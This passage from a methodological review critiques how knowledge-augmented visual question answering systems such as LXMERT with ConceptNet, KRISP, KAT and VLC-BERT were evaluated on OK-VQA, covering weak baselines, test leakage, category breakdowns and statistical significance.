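The choice of baseline is the weakest part of the comparison. The trained model that LXMERT's developers distribute scored 42.94% on OK-VQA. Shevchenko and colleagues trained their own baseline with the developers' public code, and it scored 37.26%. The code's recommended settings use 12 passes through the data in a single stage, whereas the original LXMERT paper describes 20 passes. The team could not reproduce the distributed model, and their version with added knowledge scored 3.90 points below it.

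Two copies of the same baseline differ by 5.68 points, more than three times the gain from ConceptNet. On VQA v2, the standard test of ordinary visual questions, the copies were only about one point apart (69.50% and 68.52%), so a team that checked its baseline only there would have missed most of the gap.

Other teams' results make it unlikely that 42.94% was a fluke. Garcia-Olano and colleagues averaged 43.51% with the published weights. Guo, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified End-to-End Retriever-Reader Framework for Knowledge-based VQA*, also started from a pretrained LXMERT and gave it facts from ConceptNet while it answered. Their model scored 40.94%, lower than the plain model did in the other two studies.

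| Version of LXMERT | Added knowledge | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained with public code, Shevchenko and colleagues | None | 37.26% |
| Retrained with public code, Shevchenko and colleagues | ConceptNet, in training | 39.04% |
| Pretrained weights, Guo and colleagues | ConceptNet, while answering | 40.94% |
| Developers' model, Shevchenko and colleagues | None | 42.94% |
| Published weights, Garcia-Olano and colleagues | None | 43.51% |

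The teams fine-tuned the model in different ways, so the rows cannot be used to rank the methods. The accuracy of Guo and colleagues' system fell when they ran it without ConceptNet, and fell much further when they replaced the pretrained weights with random ones.

Shevchenko and colleagues' internal comparison is still valid because both of their models used the same weaker recipe. It supports the claim that ConceptNet improved this version of LXMERT, but they reported no test of whether it would improve the stronger version. If ConceptNet mainly compensated for short pretraining, the gain would shrink or disappear with longer pretraining.

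### Test questions and test images in training

Shevchenko and colleagues chose λ on OK-VQA validation questions, although the dataset has no official validation set. Marino and colleagues took its training images from the training part of COCO, a large photo collection, and its test images from COCO's validation part. Some researchers therefore seem to call the 5,046 test questions the validation set. *ConceptBert* (Gardères, Ziaeefard and colleagues, 2020), for example, reports results on the OK-VQA "validation set" beside scores that Marino and colleagues obtained on the test questions.

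The λ for ConceptNet may therefore come from the same questions as the 39.04%. But the team also wrote "cross-validation", which usually means rotating through parts of the training data, so it is unclear which questions they used.

Choosing λ by its results on OK-VQA could have inflated the gain on that test by about 0.3 points, or a sixth of the gain. This rough estimate assumes that all six values of λ worked equally well and that their scores differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, the spread between runs that the team reported for its best model. On average, the best of six such scores lies about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. The true figure could be higher, because each λ needed its own pretraining run and the reported spread may cover only fine-tuning. The gains on the other three tests do not have this problem, because the team did not use those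 tests to choose λ.

In a second leak, the model of Shevchenko and colleagues saw images from OK-VQA's test set during pretraining, as Salaberria, Azkune and colleagues (2021) point out in *Image Captioning for Effective Use of Language Models in Knowledge-Based Visual Question Answering*. Its baseline had seen them too, so the leak does not obviously favour either model, but it can raise both scores, which makes comparisons with other teams' models unreliable. Salaberria and colleagues avoided the problem by retraining their captioning model without those images.

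OK-VQA also has two versions. Version 1.0 reduced some answers to non-words, such as "poni tail", and version 1.1 corrected this. The same model can score about half a point higher on version 1.1.

### ConceptBERT

Three other systems from 2020 and 2021 come with results both with and without outside knowledge. In each case, something else changed as well.

| System | Without the added knowledge | With it | Gain in points | What else changed |
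|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptBERT | 31.35% | 33.66% | 2.31 | Extra layers and a new way of combining inputs |
| KRISP | 37.10% | 38.90% | 1.80 | A second answering network with extra image labels |
| KAT | 49.72% | 53.09% | 3.37 | A second source of information about the image |

ConceptBERT's baseline is its image and question network, which Gardères and colleagues built on ViLBERT, a model pretrained on 3.3 million captioned images. The full system adds six layers that combine the question with ConceptNet vectors, and a module that merges the image, the question and the knowledge. The full system therefore has both more capacity and more knowledge than the baseline.

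Two of the team's variants combined ConceptNet vectors with the other inputs in simpler ways, without the new merging module. They scored 31.37% and 31.95%, at most 0.60 points above the baseline, which suggests that the module matters a great deal. The team did not report a run with the module but without ConceptNet, so the remaining gain could come from the module, the knowledge, or the two together.

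ConceptBERT also improved by 2.05 points on VQA 2.0, from 67.90% to 69.95%. This gain was nearly as large as the one on OK-VQA, even though most VQA 2.0 questions do not need outside knowledge.

As further evidence that the knowledge helps, Gardères and colleagues compare two models that never saw the image. The one given only the question scored 14.93%, and the one that also used ConceptNet scored 22.12%. The baseline looks too weak, because Salaberria and colleagues trained a version of the language model BERT on the questions alone and it reached 21.2%. They used version 1.1 of the test, which may account for a little of the difference between the two baselines, but most of the 7.19-point gain seems to come from the choice of baseline.

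### KRISP

Marino, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran the most careful of these comparisons in *KRISP*. Their system has two parts that each propose answers, and it outputs the answer with the highest score from either part. One part is a transformer, the type of network that underlies BERT and LXMERT, which reads the question and the image. The other is a graph network with about 8,000 concepts and 36,000 links from four sources: ConceptNet, Visual Genome (images with labelled objects and relations), DBpedia (facts extracted from Wikipedia) and a database of objects and their parts.

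The full system scored 32.31%, against 29.26% for the transformer alone. The two are almost the same size, at 116 million and 113 million parameters, but the graph network also receives labels from four image-recognition programs. To separate the effect of the extra network and its inputs from that of the links between concepts, the team tested the full system with its concepts connected at random. This version scored 30.15%. By this estimate, the extra network and its inputs account for 0.89 of the 3.05 points, and the real links account for the other 2.16.

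The team then repeated the comparison with different amounts of pretraining, and the gain changed considerably.

| Pretraining | Transformer alone | KRISP | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.82% | 26.28% | 4.46 |
| Text only (BERT) | 29.26% | 32.31% | 3.05 |
| BERT, then image captions | 33.19% | 35.04% | 1.85 |
| BERT, then questions from VQA v2 | 34.32% | 35.74% | 1.42 |
| BERT, then VQA v2 with answers | 37.10% | 37.79% | 0.69 |
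| As above, with the graph network pretrained too | 37.10% | 38.90% | 1.80 |

The graph added less when the transformer had already learned more. In the last two rows, the gain depends on which parts get the extra pretraining. If only the transformer gets it, the graph network is added untrained and the gain is 0.69 points. If both parts get it, the gain is 1.80 points. The second comparison is fairer to the method, since a complete system would normally be pretrained as a whole.

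Most of the retrained LXMERT's accuracy shortfall probably comes from its training recipe, and KRISP's results suggest that a knowledge graph would improve such a model more than a better-trained one.

Even KRISP's baseline is hard to reproduce exactly. Salaberria and colleagues trained their own copy of the transformer with similar pretraining and got 35.7%, 1.4 points below the figure Marino and colleagues reported. Salaberria's team changed a few details, including how the network turns its final layer into an answer, and did not use the part of VQA 2.0 that shares images with OK-VQA's test set. The 1.4-point gap is nearly as large as the gain from the graph.

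### KAT

*KAT* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combines Wikidata with the language model GPT-3. T5, a much smaller language model with 770 million parameters, writes the final answer without receiving the image. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, compares regions of the image with 423,520 Wikidata entries and passes the 40 closest to T5. GPT-3 takes a machine-written caption and the question, and generates a candidate answer and a reason for it.

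KAT scored 44.25% with Wikidata only, 49.72% with GPT-3 only, and 53.09% with both. The team's highest figure, 54.41%, combines three separately trained models, so it is not comparable with the result of a single model. T5 with no added knowledge scored 18.56%, but it is not a fair baseline for measuring Wikidata's contribution because it saw only the question. An entry such as "golden retriever" gives the model information about the picture, namely that it contains a dog, in addition to any facts about dogs.

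Lin and Byrne (2022), in *Retrieval Augmented Visual Question Answering with Outside Knowledge*, measured how much a text description of the image improves accuracy without a knowledge base. Their T5, also with 770 million parameters, scored 28.05% with the question alone and 40.95% with a list of detected objects added. Adding the objects' attributes, a caption and any text visible in the image raised the score to 46.16%, almost 2 points above KAT with Wikidata. A fair baseline for KAT would have included such a description.

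The 3.37 points that Wikidata added to GPT-3 are harder to dismiss, since GPT-3 already had a caption. But here too the entries may have helped by describing the image. In one example from Gui and colleagues, the question was about a bench with a Coca-Cola logo. GPT-3 alone could not identify the logo from the caption, so its answer reflected only that the bench was red. CLIP matched the logo to the right Wikidata entry, and the full system answered correctly.

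### Scores without a knowledge graph

Between 2020 and 2022, models without a knowledge graph overtook the systems above, mainly by using larger language models. Salaberria and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of T5 on OK-VQA, giving each the question and a machine-written caption of the image.

| Parameters in T5 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|
| 60 million | 29.2% |
| 220 million | 36.1% |
| 770 million | 40.8% |
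| 3 billion | 44.0% |
| 11 billion | 47.9% |

Each increase in model size added 3 to 7 points, more than ConceptNet added to LXMERT. PICa, another 2021 system, scored 48.0% using five runs of GPT-3 with captions and object labels. Salaberria and colleagues note that PICa used about fifteen times as many parameters to match their largest model, though it needed no fine-tuning.

Comparing two systems of different sizes reveals little about the value of a knowledge graph. Lin and Byrne make the same point about KAT, arguing that replacing T5 with GPT-3 can produce a large improvement by itself.

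Their own experiment is a good example of a fair test. They kept T5 and its description of the image the same and added five documents from a collection that other researchers had gathered with Google Search, which raised accuracy from 46.16% to 51.22%. Training the search component together with T5 raised it to 53.81%, and using 50 documents when answering raised it to 54.48%. On 17.3% of the test questions, the final system was right and T5 without documents was wrong, but this figure leaves out questions where the documents turned a right answer into a wrong one. The documents are ordinary text, so the result concerns outside knowledge in general. The collection covers both the test and training questions, which probably made useful documents easier to find.

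All of these scores are old. ConceptBERT, KRISP and KAT appeared before A-OKVQA, so their original papers could not report results on it. Today's models are much larger than the T5 that reached 54.48% in 2022 and learn from far more images and text, so that figure should not be read as the current state of the art.

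## Splitting accuracy by question type

Shevchenko and colleagues' overall gain of 1.78 points on OK-VQA could be concentrated in certain question types, as we would expect if commonsense knowledge caused it, or spread evenly across them, as we would expect if it came from better word vectors. To tell which, we need a number that compares the gains on different question types.

### Comparing two gains

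The comparison uses four accuracies. Let A_need be the baseline's accuracy on questions that need the added knowledge and A_rest its accuracy on the other questions. A′_need and A′_rest are the accuracies of the model with the knowledge. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two gains:

D = (A′_need − A_need) − (A′_rest − A_rest)

A clearly positive D indicates a selective gain, and a D near zero indicates a uniform gain. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences and use it to separate the effect of a policy from changes that would have happened anyway.

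Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and half of them need everyday facts. The baseline gets 40% of those questions right and 50% of the others, so its overall accuracy is 45%. Three hypothetical methods of adding knowledge each raise overall accuracy to 48.5%.

| Pattern | Questions that need the knowledge | Other questions | Overall gain | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gain | 40% to 46% | 50% to 51% | 3.5 | 5 |
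| Uniform gain | 40% to 43.5% | 50% to 53.5% | 3.5 | 0 |
| Gain on one type, loss on the other | 40% to 50% | 50% to 47% | 3.5 | 13 |

The method with the largest D makes the model worse on half of the test. This can happen when a model applies facts to questions that don't need them. D can also be positive when both accuracies fall, as long as accuracy falls less on the questions that need the knowledge. Researchers should therefore report both gains along with D.

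Even a gain only on questions that need outside knowledge does not prove that the added facts caused it. Those questions may also contain rarer words, in which case better word vectors would help them most.

A uniform gain is also ambiguous if every question in the test needs outside knowledge. OK-VQA has this problem because it has no comparison group of ordinary questions. A researcher can only compare topics that ConceptNet covers well with topics it covers badly, and someone has to sort the topics into those two groups.

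### How questions get their types

Researchers were scoring VQA models by question type before OK-VQA. Kafle and Kanan (2017), in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, introduced TDIUC, a dataset of about 1.65 million questions in 12 types, including object presence, colour, counting and position. They used templates and text patterns to sort questions from older datasets. For example, they classed a question as counting if it began with "How many" and its answer was a whole number from 1 to 16. Software generated more questions from image annotations, and volunteers wrote those about feelings and the uses of objects. One type contains absurd questions about things that are not in the picture, and the right answer to these is "Does not apply".

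Their concern was that the most common types dominate overall accuracy. In the photographic part of the original VQA dataset, a 15% improvement on questions beginning with "Is" or "Are" would raise the overall score by more than 5%. Answering every "Why" and "Where" question correctly would raise it by only 4.1%. They therefore proposed the mean-per-type score, which averages the accuracies A_t of the *T* types and gives each type the same weight:

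mean-per-type = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T) / T

They also used the harmonic mean, *T* divided by the sum of 1/A_t, which gives more weight to question types with low accuracy. A model with 90% on one type and 30% on another has an arithmetic mean of 60% but a harmonic mean of 45%.

The choice of score changed which model looked better. A simple four-layer network had higher overall accuracy than MCB, a more elaborate model (81.07% vs. 79.20%), but MCB had the higher arithmetic mean-per-type score (65.75% vs. 60.87%). The simple network's lead in overall accuracy came largely from absurd and object-presence questions, which make up 62% of TDIUC.

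Kafle and Kanan also used question types to explain what one component does, as Shevchenko and colleagues later did for ConceptNet. They compared MCB with and without spatial attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to the parts of the image relevant to the question. With attention, accuracy on colour questions rose from 56.93% to 68.54%, while accuracy on recognising sports rose by only 0.30 points. This fits the mechanism, because a model has to find an object before it can name its colour. Counting also requires locating objects, so by this explanation it should also have improved substantially, but its accuracy rose by only 0.72 points, less than ten of the other eleven types. Kafle and Kanan nevertheless listed counting among the types with the most pronounced gains.

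TDIUC's question types describe visual tasks, so they are of little use for measuring commonsense. The closest type covers the uses of objects (for example, what can break glass) and has only 521 questions. Those 521 questions count as much in the mean-per-type score as the 657,134 about object presence.

Marino and colleagues assigned OK-VQA's topic labels by having five crowdworkers vote on each question. If no category got the most votes, the question went into "Other". That group therefore contains questions whose topic was unclear to the workers, and these questions may need as much commonsense as any others.

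Questions on the same topic can require different things. Plants and Animals includes "What sound does this animal make?", which a small child can answer, and "What phylum does this animal belong to?", which requires school biology. People and Everyday Life includes "What kind of hairstyle does the woman in the black shirt have?", which mostly requires recognizing the hairstyle and knowing its name. A gain in any of these categories could therefore come from commonsense knowledge, factual knowledge, vocabulary, or better recognition of what is in the picture.

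**Rules based on wording.** VCR sorts its questions about film scenes by their wording into types that are closer to kinds of reasoning. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) lists seven: explanation (38%), activity (24%), what happens before or after (13%), mental states (8%), people's roles (7%), the scene (5%) and hypothetical situations (5%). The shares add up to 100%, but *From Recognition to Cognition* points out that the types overlap, since one answer may take several kinds of inference. Wording is also an imperfect guide to the knowledge required. Explaining why someone is wearing sunglasses indoors takes some knowledge of people, but a model can often identify what two people are doing without outside knowledge. Like OK-VQA, VCR has no group of questions meant to be answerable without commonsense.

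CommonsenseQA, a text-only test of 12,247 questions, comes from the knowledge graph ConceptNet. Crowdworkers received one concept and three others linked to it, and wrote a question that only one of the three answered correctly. Each question can be sorted by the relation that links its concept to the answer. AtLocation, for example, links "revolving door" to "bank". This sorting identifies the type of knowledge precisely, but a model trained on ConceptNet has an advantage on every type because all the questions were built from ConceptNet.

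### ConceptNet's gains by OK-VQA category

Shevchenko and colleagues reported accuracy in all eleven OK-VQA question groups for the baseline and for the three ways of using the alignment loss. The table gives each variant's gain over the baseline in percentage points, sorted by the gain from using ConceptNet in pretraining only, the best variant overall. The shares refer to the whole dataset.

| Category | Share of questions | LXMERT | Pretraining only | Fine-tuning only | Both stages |
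|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography, History, Language and Culture | 3% | 32.58% | +5.81 | +1.08 | +3.92 |
| Brands, Companies and Products | 3% | 29.34% | +2.60 | −0.31 | +2.13 |
| Vehicles and Transportation | 16% | 34.91% | +2.49 | −0.45 | +2.20 |
| Other | 12% | 35.96% | +2.46 | −0.21 | +1.09 |
| Objects, Material and Clothing | 8% | 35.22% | +2.44 | +0.67 | +3.84 |
| People and Everyday Life | 9% | 32.68% | +2.38 | −0.11 | +1.40 |
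| Plants and Animals | 17% | 35.75% | +1.45 | −0.24 | +0.41 |
| Sports and Recreation | 12% | 46.41% | +1.11 | −0.39 | +0.11 |
| Cooking and Food | 15% | 40.16% | +0.66 | −0.43 | +0.73 |
| Weather and Climate | 3% | 48.68% | −0.05 | −2.84 | +0.88 |
| Science and Technology | 2% | 35.79% | −3.81 | −0.63 | −2.06 |

Weighting the pretraining gains in the table by each category's share gives 1.76 points, almost the same as the reported overall gain of 1.78. The mean-per-type score rises slightly less, by 1.59 points, because it gives the small science category the same weight as the large plants and animals category.

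Shevchenko and colleagues wrote that the gains were high in categories that match ConceptNet's coverage, such as the properties of objects and the behaviour of people. They named objects and clothing, people and everyday life, brands, and vehicles, which their table caption describes as related to commonsense knowledge. They also warned against reading too much into the results because some categories are very small, with only 141 test questions in geography and history and 84 in science.

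If their four categories are the questions that need the knowledge, the average gain, weighted by share, is 2.46 points for those questions and 1.36 for the rest, so D is 1.10. With ConceptNet in both stages, the averages are 2.36 and 0.67, so D is 1.69. Both values of D are positive, as the commonsense explanation predicts.

But the details fit this explanation less well. "Other" gained 2.46 points with ConceptNet in pretraining, the same as the average for the four commonsense categories. It gained only 1.09 with ConceptNet in both stages, so this match depends on the variant. The largest gain came in geography, history, language and culture. Many questions in that category ask about named places and events, which ConceptNet's developers deliberately left to other resources. Shevchenko and colleagues explain that some of the questions have little to do with the topic, such as one about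 which fruit comes from the trees in the picture. That is a fair point, but the brands category is about as small and was labeled by the same workers, and Shevchenko and colleagues count its gain as evidence.

The cooking and food category may give the commonsense explanation its weakest support. ConceptNet contains everyday facts about food, and Marino and colleagues found that "vitamin c" was one of the most characteristic answers in this category. Yet accuracy on these questions, which make up 15% of the total, rose only 0.66 points.

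Better word vectors would explain some of these results at least as well as commonsense knowledge would. After training with ConceptNet, the nearest neighbours of "argentina" in LXMERT's vocabulary were "argentine", "uruguay", "paraguay" and "mendoza". In the baseline, they included "questioned" and "neutron". The neighbours of "playstation" changed from "splendid" and "indo" to "xbox" and "wii". A model that has learned which words name countries and which name game consoles may well do better on questions about geography and brands without having learned any commonsense knowledge.

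### When were the commonsense categories chosen?

The value of D depends on which categories count as needing commonsense, so the test is fair only if those categories are chosen before the results are known. Shevchenko and colleagues don't mention choosing them in advance. They start from the categories with high gains and then explain why ConceptNet should help with them. Apart from geography and "Other", the four categories they chose are exactly those that gained more than 2 points in pretraining. If a researcher picks the categories with the largest gains, D will be positive even when the differences between categories are due to chance.

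Someone who knew only the category names and a few typical ConceptNet triples, such as (dog, HasA, tail) and (orange, HasProperty, healthy), might reasonably have chosen a different list: objects and clothing; people and everyday life; cooking and food; plants and animals; and weather. These five groups gained 1.45 points on average with ConceptNet in pretraining, compared with 2.09 for the other six, so D is −0.64. With ConceptNet in both stages, D is −0.10.

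This list is no more correct than the original, but switching to it changes the sign of D. The category labels don't determine which list to use, so the breakdown gives little support to either explanation.

Marino and colleagues' breakdown for Wikipedia retrieval, published with OK-VQA, has a similar weakness. They added the same retrieval component to two VQA models, MUTAN and BAN, and highlighted brands, science and cooking, where accuracy improved with both. They did not comment on people and everyday life, where accuracy rose by 4.96 points with MUTAN, more than in science (4.28) or cooking (2.21). Accuracy on geography and history rose by 3.12 points with MUTAN but fell by 5.39 with BAN, although the articles came from the same source. Swings this large in a small category could be due to chance, which should be checked before explaining any of them.

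### Commonsense questions in a text-only test

Grouping questions by the reasoning they require makes a better test than grouping them by topic. Ma, Francis and colleagues (2019) grouped questions by reasoning in *Towards Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering*, two years before the LXMERT study, though for text without images. They used DREAM, a set of multiple-choice questions about dialogues from English exams for foreign learners. In one dialogue, a woman says her sixty-mile drive to work doesn't seem that far, and the question is how she feels about it.

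DREAM's developers had sorted about 500 of its test questions by the reasoning they require: matching the answer to the text, summarising, logic, arithmetic, commonsense, or a combination. Many of these questions need no commonsense, and they serve as the comparison group that OK-VQA lacks.

Ma and colleagues added knowledge in two ways to a question-answering model built on the language model BERT. In *injection*, the model received relevant triples as short sentences along with the dialogue, and an attention layer combined them with the text. The triples came from ConceptNet or from a version of COMET that generates them in the style of ATOMIC, a graph about people's motives and reactions. In *pretraining*, BERT trained on sentences from the Open Mind Common Sense collection or from ATOMIC before training on the DREAM questions.

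Their baseline scored 69.8% overall on DREAM's test set, compared with 69.6% for ConceptNet injection and 70.1% for ATOMIC injection. Pretraining lowered accuracy to 62.6% and 58.8%. The table breaks the results down by question type, pooling their seven question groups into questions that involve commonsense, alone or in combination, and the rest.

| Method | Gain on 196 commonsense questions | Gain on 308 other questions | D |
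|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet injection | +1.5 | −0.6 | 2.2 |
| ATOMIC injection | +5.1 | −0.3 | 5.4 |
| Open Mind pretraining | −9.2 | −7.8 | −1.4 |
| ATOMIC pretraining | −7.7 | −13.0 | 5.3 |

ATOMIC injection comes closest to the selective pattern. It helped on commonsense questions and left the others almost unchanged. Ma and colleagues had reason to expect this because they had noticed that many DREAM questions are about speakers' opinions and feelings, so the result is better evidence than a pattern noticed only after the results were in.

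With ConceptNet, the gain on commonsense questions came entirely from the 60 that combine commonsense with summarising, where accuracy rose from 70.0% to 78.3%. The model got one fewer question right in each of the other two commonsense groups. On questions that need only matching, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 83.3%, which suggests the extra sentences distracted the model from answers stated in the dialogue.

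ATOMIC pretraining has almost the same D as ATOMIC injection, but it lowered accuracy on both kinds of question. Its D is positive only because accuracy fell less on commonsense questions. Ma and colleagues concluded that pretraining shifts a model towards the knowledge base's own domain and favours commonsense questions. The pooled results support this for ATOMIC but not for Open Mind Common Sense, where accuracy fell slightly more on commonsense questions.

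On CommonsenseQA, injecting ConceptNet raised accuracy from 64.1% to 67.3%, with gains of 1.0 to 11.1 points on all eight relation types. These questions were all built from ConceptNet, so we would expect gains on every type whether the model had learned general commonsense or become familiar with the graph.

The result for ATOMIC pretraining is more informative because the knowledge came from a different graph. Overall accuracy fell to 61.2%, and six of the eight question types got worse. The two that improved concern desires, which ATOMIC covers in detail. Desires rose by 7.4 points and CausesDesire by 3.6. Ma and colleagues concluded that outside knowledge helps only when its type matches that of the questions. But the same two types also rose by more than 7 points after Open Mind pretraining and after ConceptNet injection, so they may simply be easy to improve. The gains from ATOMIC amount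 to two more correct answers on the 27 Desires questions and one more on the 28 CausesDesire questions.

### VLC-BERT and questions filtered for commonsense

Ravi and colleagues built VLC-BERT, a vision-language model that receives everyday facts that COMET generates for each question. They expected these facts to help with only some questions, because COMET can't help a model identify what is to the left of a computer, read a sign or recall where a dish was invented. An average over the whole test would hide the gain on questions that do need commonsense knowledge, so they wrote rules to select those questions.

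Ravi and colleagues give the rules in their supplementary material. A program removed a question if it met any of these conditions:

- The question or one of its answers contained a named person, place, organisation or similar entity.
- The question or one of its answers contained a number or a colour.
- The question contained a word for direction, such as "left", "behind" or "under".
- The question contained a word for a symbol or name, such as "logo", "company" or "brand".
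- The question contained a word for time, such as "century", "year" or "day".

They called the remaining questions commonsense subsets. The A-OKVQA figures come from the validation questions because the test answers are not public.

| Questions | VLC-BERT without COMET | With COMET | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA, all | 42.29% | 43.14% | 0.85 |
| OK-VQA, commonsense subset | 47.40% | 48.21% | 0.81 |
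| A-OKVQA, all | 43.46% | 44.95% | 1.49 |
| A-OKVQA, commonsense subset | 46.52% | 49.53% | 3.01 |

Ravi and colleagues took these results as support for their claim that COMET improves the model's answers to questions that need outside knowledge. On A-OKVQA, the gain does look larger for those questions. On OK-VQA, it looks uniform, because the gain on the subset is no larger than the gain on the whole test.

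The table compares each subset with a total that includes it, which understates any difference. The gain on the removed questions follows from the other two gains if *p* is the subset's share of the test:

G_rest = (G_all − p × G_subset) / (1 − p)

Ravi and colleagues don't give the size of the subsets. If each contained half the questions in its test set, the added knowledge would have changed accuracy on the removed A-OKVQA questions by −0.03 points, and D would be about 3.0. On OK-VQA, it would have raised accuracy on the removed questions by 0.89 points, and D would be about −0.1. Other plausible shares would change D somewhat on A-OKVQA but leave it close to zero on OK-VQA.

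The rules are easy to reproduce and don't depend on the model's results, which avoids the problem with categories chosen afterwards. But they misclassify some questions. "Behind the mirrors shown here there is likely what kind of cabinet?" is a good commonsense question, but the rules remove it because it contains "behind". They keep "What sort of room is this woman sitting in?" because it contains none of the listed words, although a model can answer it by recognising the room. Errors in both directions make the two groups more alike, which pushes D towards zero and may explain part of the weak result on OK-VQA.

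VLC-BERT's accuracy by OK-VQA topic also tests the claim about ConceptNet, because its knowledge source, COMET, learned from ConceptNet and ATOMIC. Shevchenko and colleagues had linked four categories to commonsense before this experiment, so their list can serve as a prediction. Those four categories gained 0.64 points on average, while the others gained 0.91. Objects and clothing hardly changed (+0.09), and people and everyday life fell slightly (−0.14). Cooking and food, which had gained little with the alignment loss, rose by 2.68 points, and science, which had fallen by 3.81 in the LXMERT study, rose by 1.19. Plants and animals lost 0.93 points and weather lost 1.71.

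The two studies agree most on geography and history (+3.26 with COMET) and on brands (+2.21). Neither category obviously requires commonsense, and together they contain about 6% of the questions. The methods differ enough that their gains need not match, but the breakdowns should be more similar than this if they reflected ConceptNet's coverage.

Most of VLC-BERT's accuracy came from sources other than COMET. Training on ordinary VQA questions before A-OKVQA raised its A-OKVQA accuracy from 36.24% to 43.46%, almost five times the gain from COMET. The gain from COMET also depended on how the model received the sentences. When it received the sentence vectors directly, without the attention layer that weighs them, accuracy was 43.64%, only 0.18 points above the model without COMET.

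Ravi and colleagues also sorted 50 of the full model's wrong answers on A-OKVQA by type of error. The largest group, 46%, were failures to understand the scene, including cases where the two object names passed to COMET did not describe it well enough. Better facts about the world would probably not have been enough to correct these errors.

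## Checking that a difference between categories is larger than chance

In the OK-VQA breakdown for ConceptNet, the largest gain was in geography and history (141 test questions) and the largest loss was in science (84). These are the two smallest categories, and chance alone would tend to produce this pattern because an average over few questions varies more than an average over many. The gain amounts to about eight questions and the loss to about three.

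### Random seeds and test questions

Two models' scores can differ by chance for two reasons. The same training recipe produces a slightly different model with each random seed. The test also contains only some of the questions people could have written, and a different selection would give a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population and aims to estimate how a model would do on all of it.

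Repeated training averages out the noise from random seeds but not the noise from the choice of questions. Shevchenko and colleagues trained with three seeds, and their OK-VQA scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. If seeds were the only source of noise, the overall gain of 1.78 points would be uncertain by only about 0.2 points. But all the runs answered the same 84 science questions, so if those questions happen to suit the baseline, averaging over runs won't correct for it.

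Miller gives an example with two language models whose answers to the same question may vary. With 198 questions and one answer per question, the smallest difference a test would reliably detect is 13.2 points. Ten answers per question reduce this to 7.5 points, but by the same formula, getting below about 6.6 would require more questions, no matter how many answers each one gets.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) measured both kinds of noise in *The MultiBERTs*. They pretrained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds and compared two ways of weakening its association between gender and occupation, using a test that covered 60 occupations. They calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Allowing only for the choice of seeds gave 0.005, which looks conclusive. Allowing only for the choice of occupations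 gave 0.053, and allowing for both gave 0.132. Shevchenko and colleagues report a standard deviation across seeds, which corresponds to the first calculation, the one with the smallest p-value.

### The standard error of a paired difference

The standard error of a gain is its typical distance from the gain that a test with unlimited questions would show. When two models answer the same questions, the calculation starts from the difference on each question. If *aᵢ* is the baseline's score on question *i* and *bᵢ* the score of the model with added knowledge, then

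dᵢ = bᵢ − aᵢ

SE = √(Var(d) / n)

where *n* is the number of questions. The range from 1.96 standard errors below the measured gain to 1.96 above it is a 95% confidence interval. If it includes zero, the gain is not statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

If every answer is simply right or wrong, each *dᵢ* is 1 (corrected), −1 (spoiled) or 0 (unchanged). The variance is then close to *c*, the share of questions whose answer changed between right and wrong, so

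SE ≈ √(c / n)

Shevchenko and colleagues published average scores but no results for individual questions, so the value of *c* is an assumption. With *c* = 15%, the standard error is √(0.15 / 84) = 4.2 points for science and √(0.15 / 141) = 3.3 points for geography. The table uses the same *c* for all eleven groups and covers the model that used ConceptNet only in pretraining. The question counts for groups other than science and geography are estimates from each group's share of the whole dataset.

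| Category | Test questions | Gain in points | Standard error | Gain ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and Animals | about 860 | +1.45 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Vehicles and Transportation | about 810 | +2.49 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Cooking and Food | about 760 | +0.66 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Sports and Recreation | about 610 | +1.11 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Other | about 610 | +2.46 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| People and Everyday Life | about 450 | +2.38 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
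| Objects, Material and Clothing | about 400 | +2.44 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Brands, Companies and Products | about 150 | +2.60 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Weather and Climate | about 150 | −0.05 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Geography, History, Language and Culture | 141 | +5.81 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Science and Technology | 84 | −3.81 | 4.2 | −0.9 |

None of the eleven changes reaches 1.96 standard errors. The overall gain of 1.78 points does, because it is measured on all 5,046 test questions. Its standard error is about 0.55 points, which puts the gain more than three standard errors from zero. ConceptNet very probably improved this version of LXMERT, but the breakdown can't show which question types improved.

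These figures depend on the assumption that 15% of answers changed. If only 10% changed, the standard error for geography would be 2.7 points and its gain would just pass the threshold. If 25% changed, the standard error would be 4.2 points. Partial credit makes the estimated standard errors slightly too high, since a score that rises from 0 to 0.6 adds less to the variance than one that rises from 0 to 1.

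For a category as small as science, an exact calculation is safer than the formula. McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the models disagree. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same data. Suppose 13 of the 84 science answers changed, five from wrong to right and eight from right to wrong. If each change were equally likely to go either way, 13 changes would split at least this unevenly 58% of the time. For geography, a split at least as uneven as 15 corrected and 7 spoiled would occur 13% of the time.

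Comparing the two science scores as if they came from different sets of questions would give a standard error of about 7.3 points, instead of 4.2 with pairing. Pairing removes the part of the noise that comes from some questions being hard for both models.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. This is nearly true of OK-VQA, which has almost as many images as questions, but FVQA has 2.7 questions per image and SNLI-VE about 18. A model that misreads one image may get several questions about it wrong. Miller corrects for this by calculating the standard error from clusters of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times as large.

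### Testing eleven categories at once

A 5% threshold allows one false alarm in twenty when the added knowledge has no effect. With eleven independent categories, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 43%

Shevchenko and colleagues' breakdown has 33 comparisons with the baseline, eleven for each of three training variants. If the comparisons were independent and no variant truly differed from the baseline, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level would be 82%. The actual chance is lower because the variants share a baseline and a set of questions.

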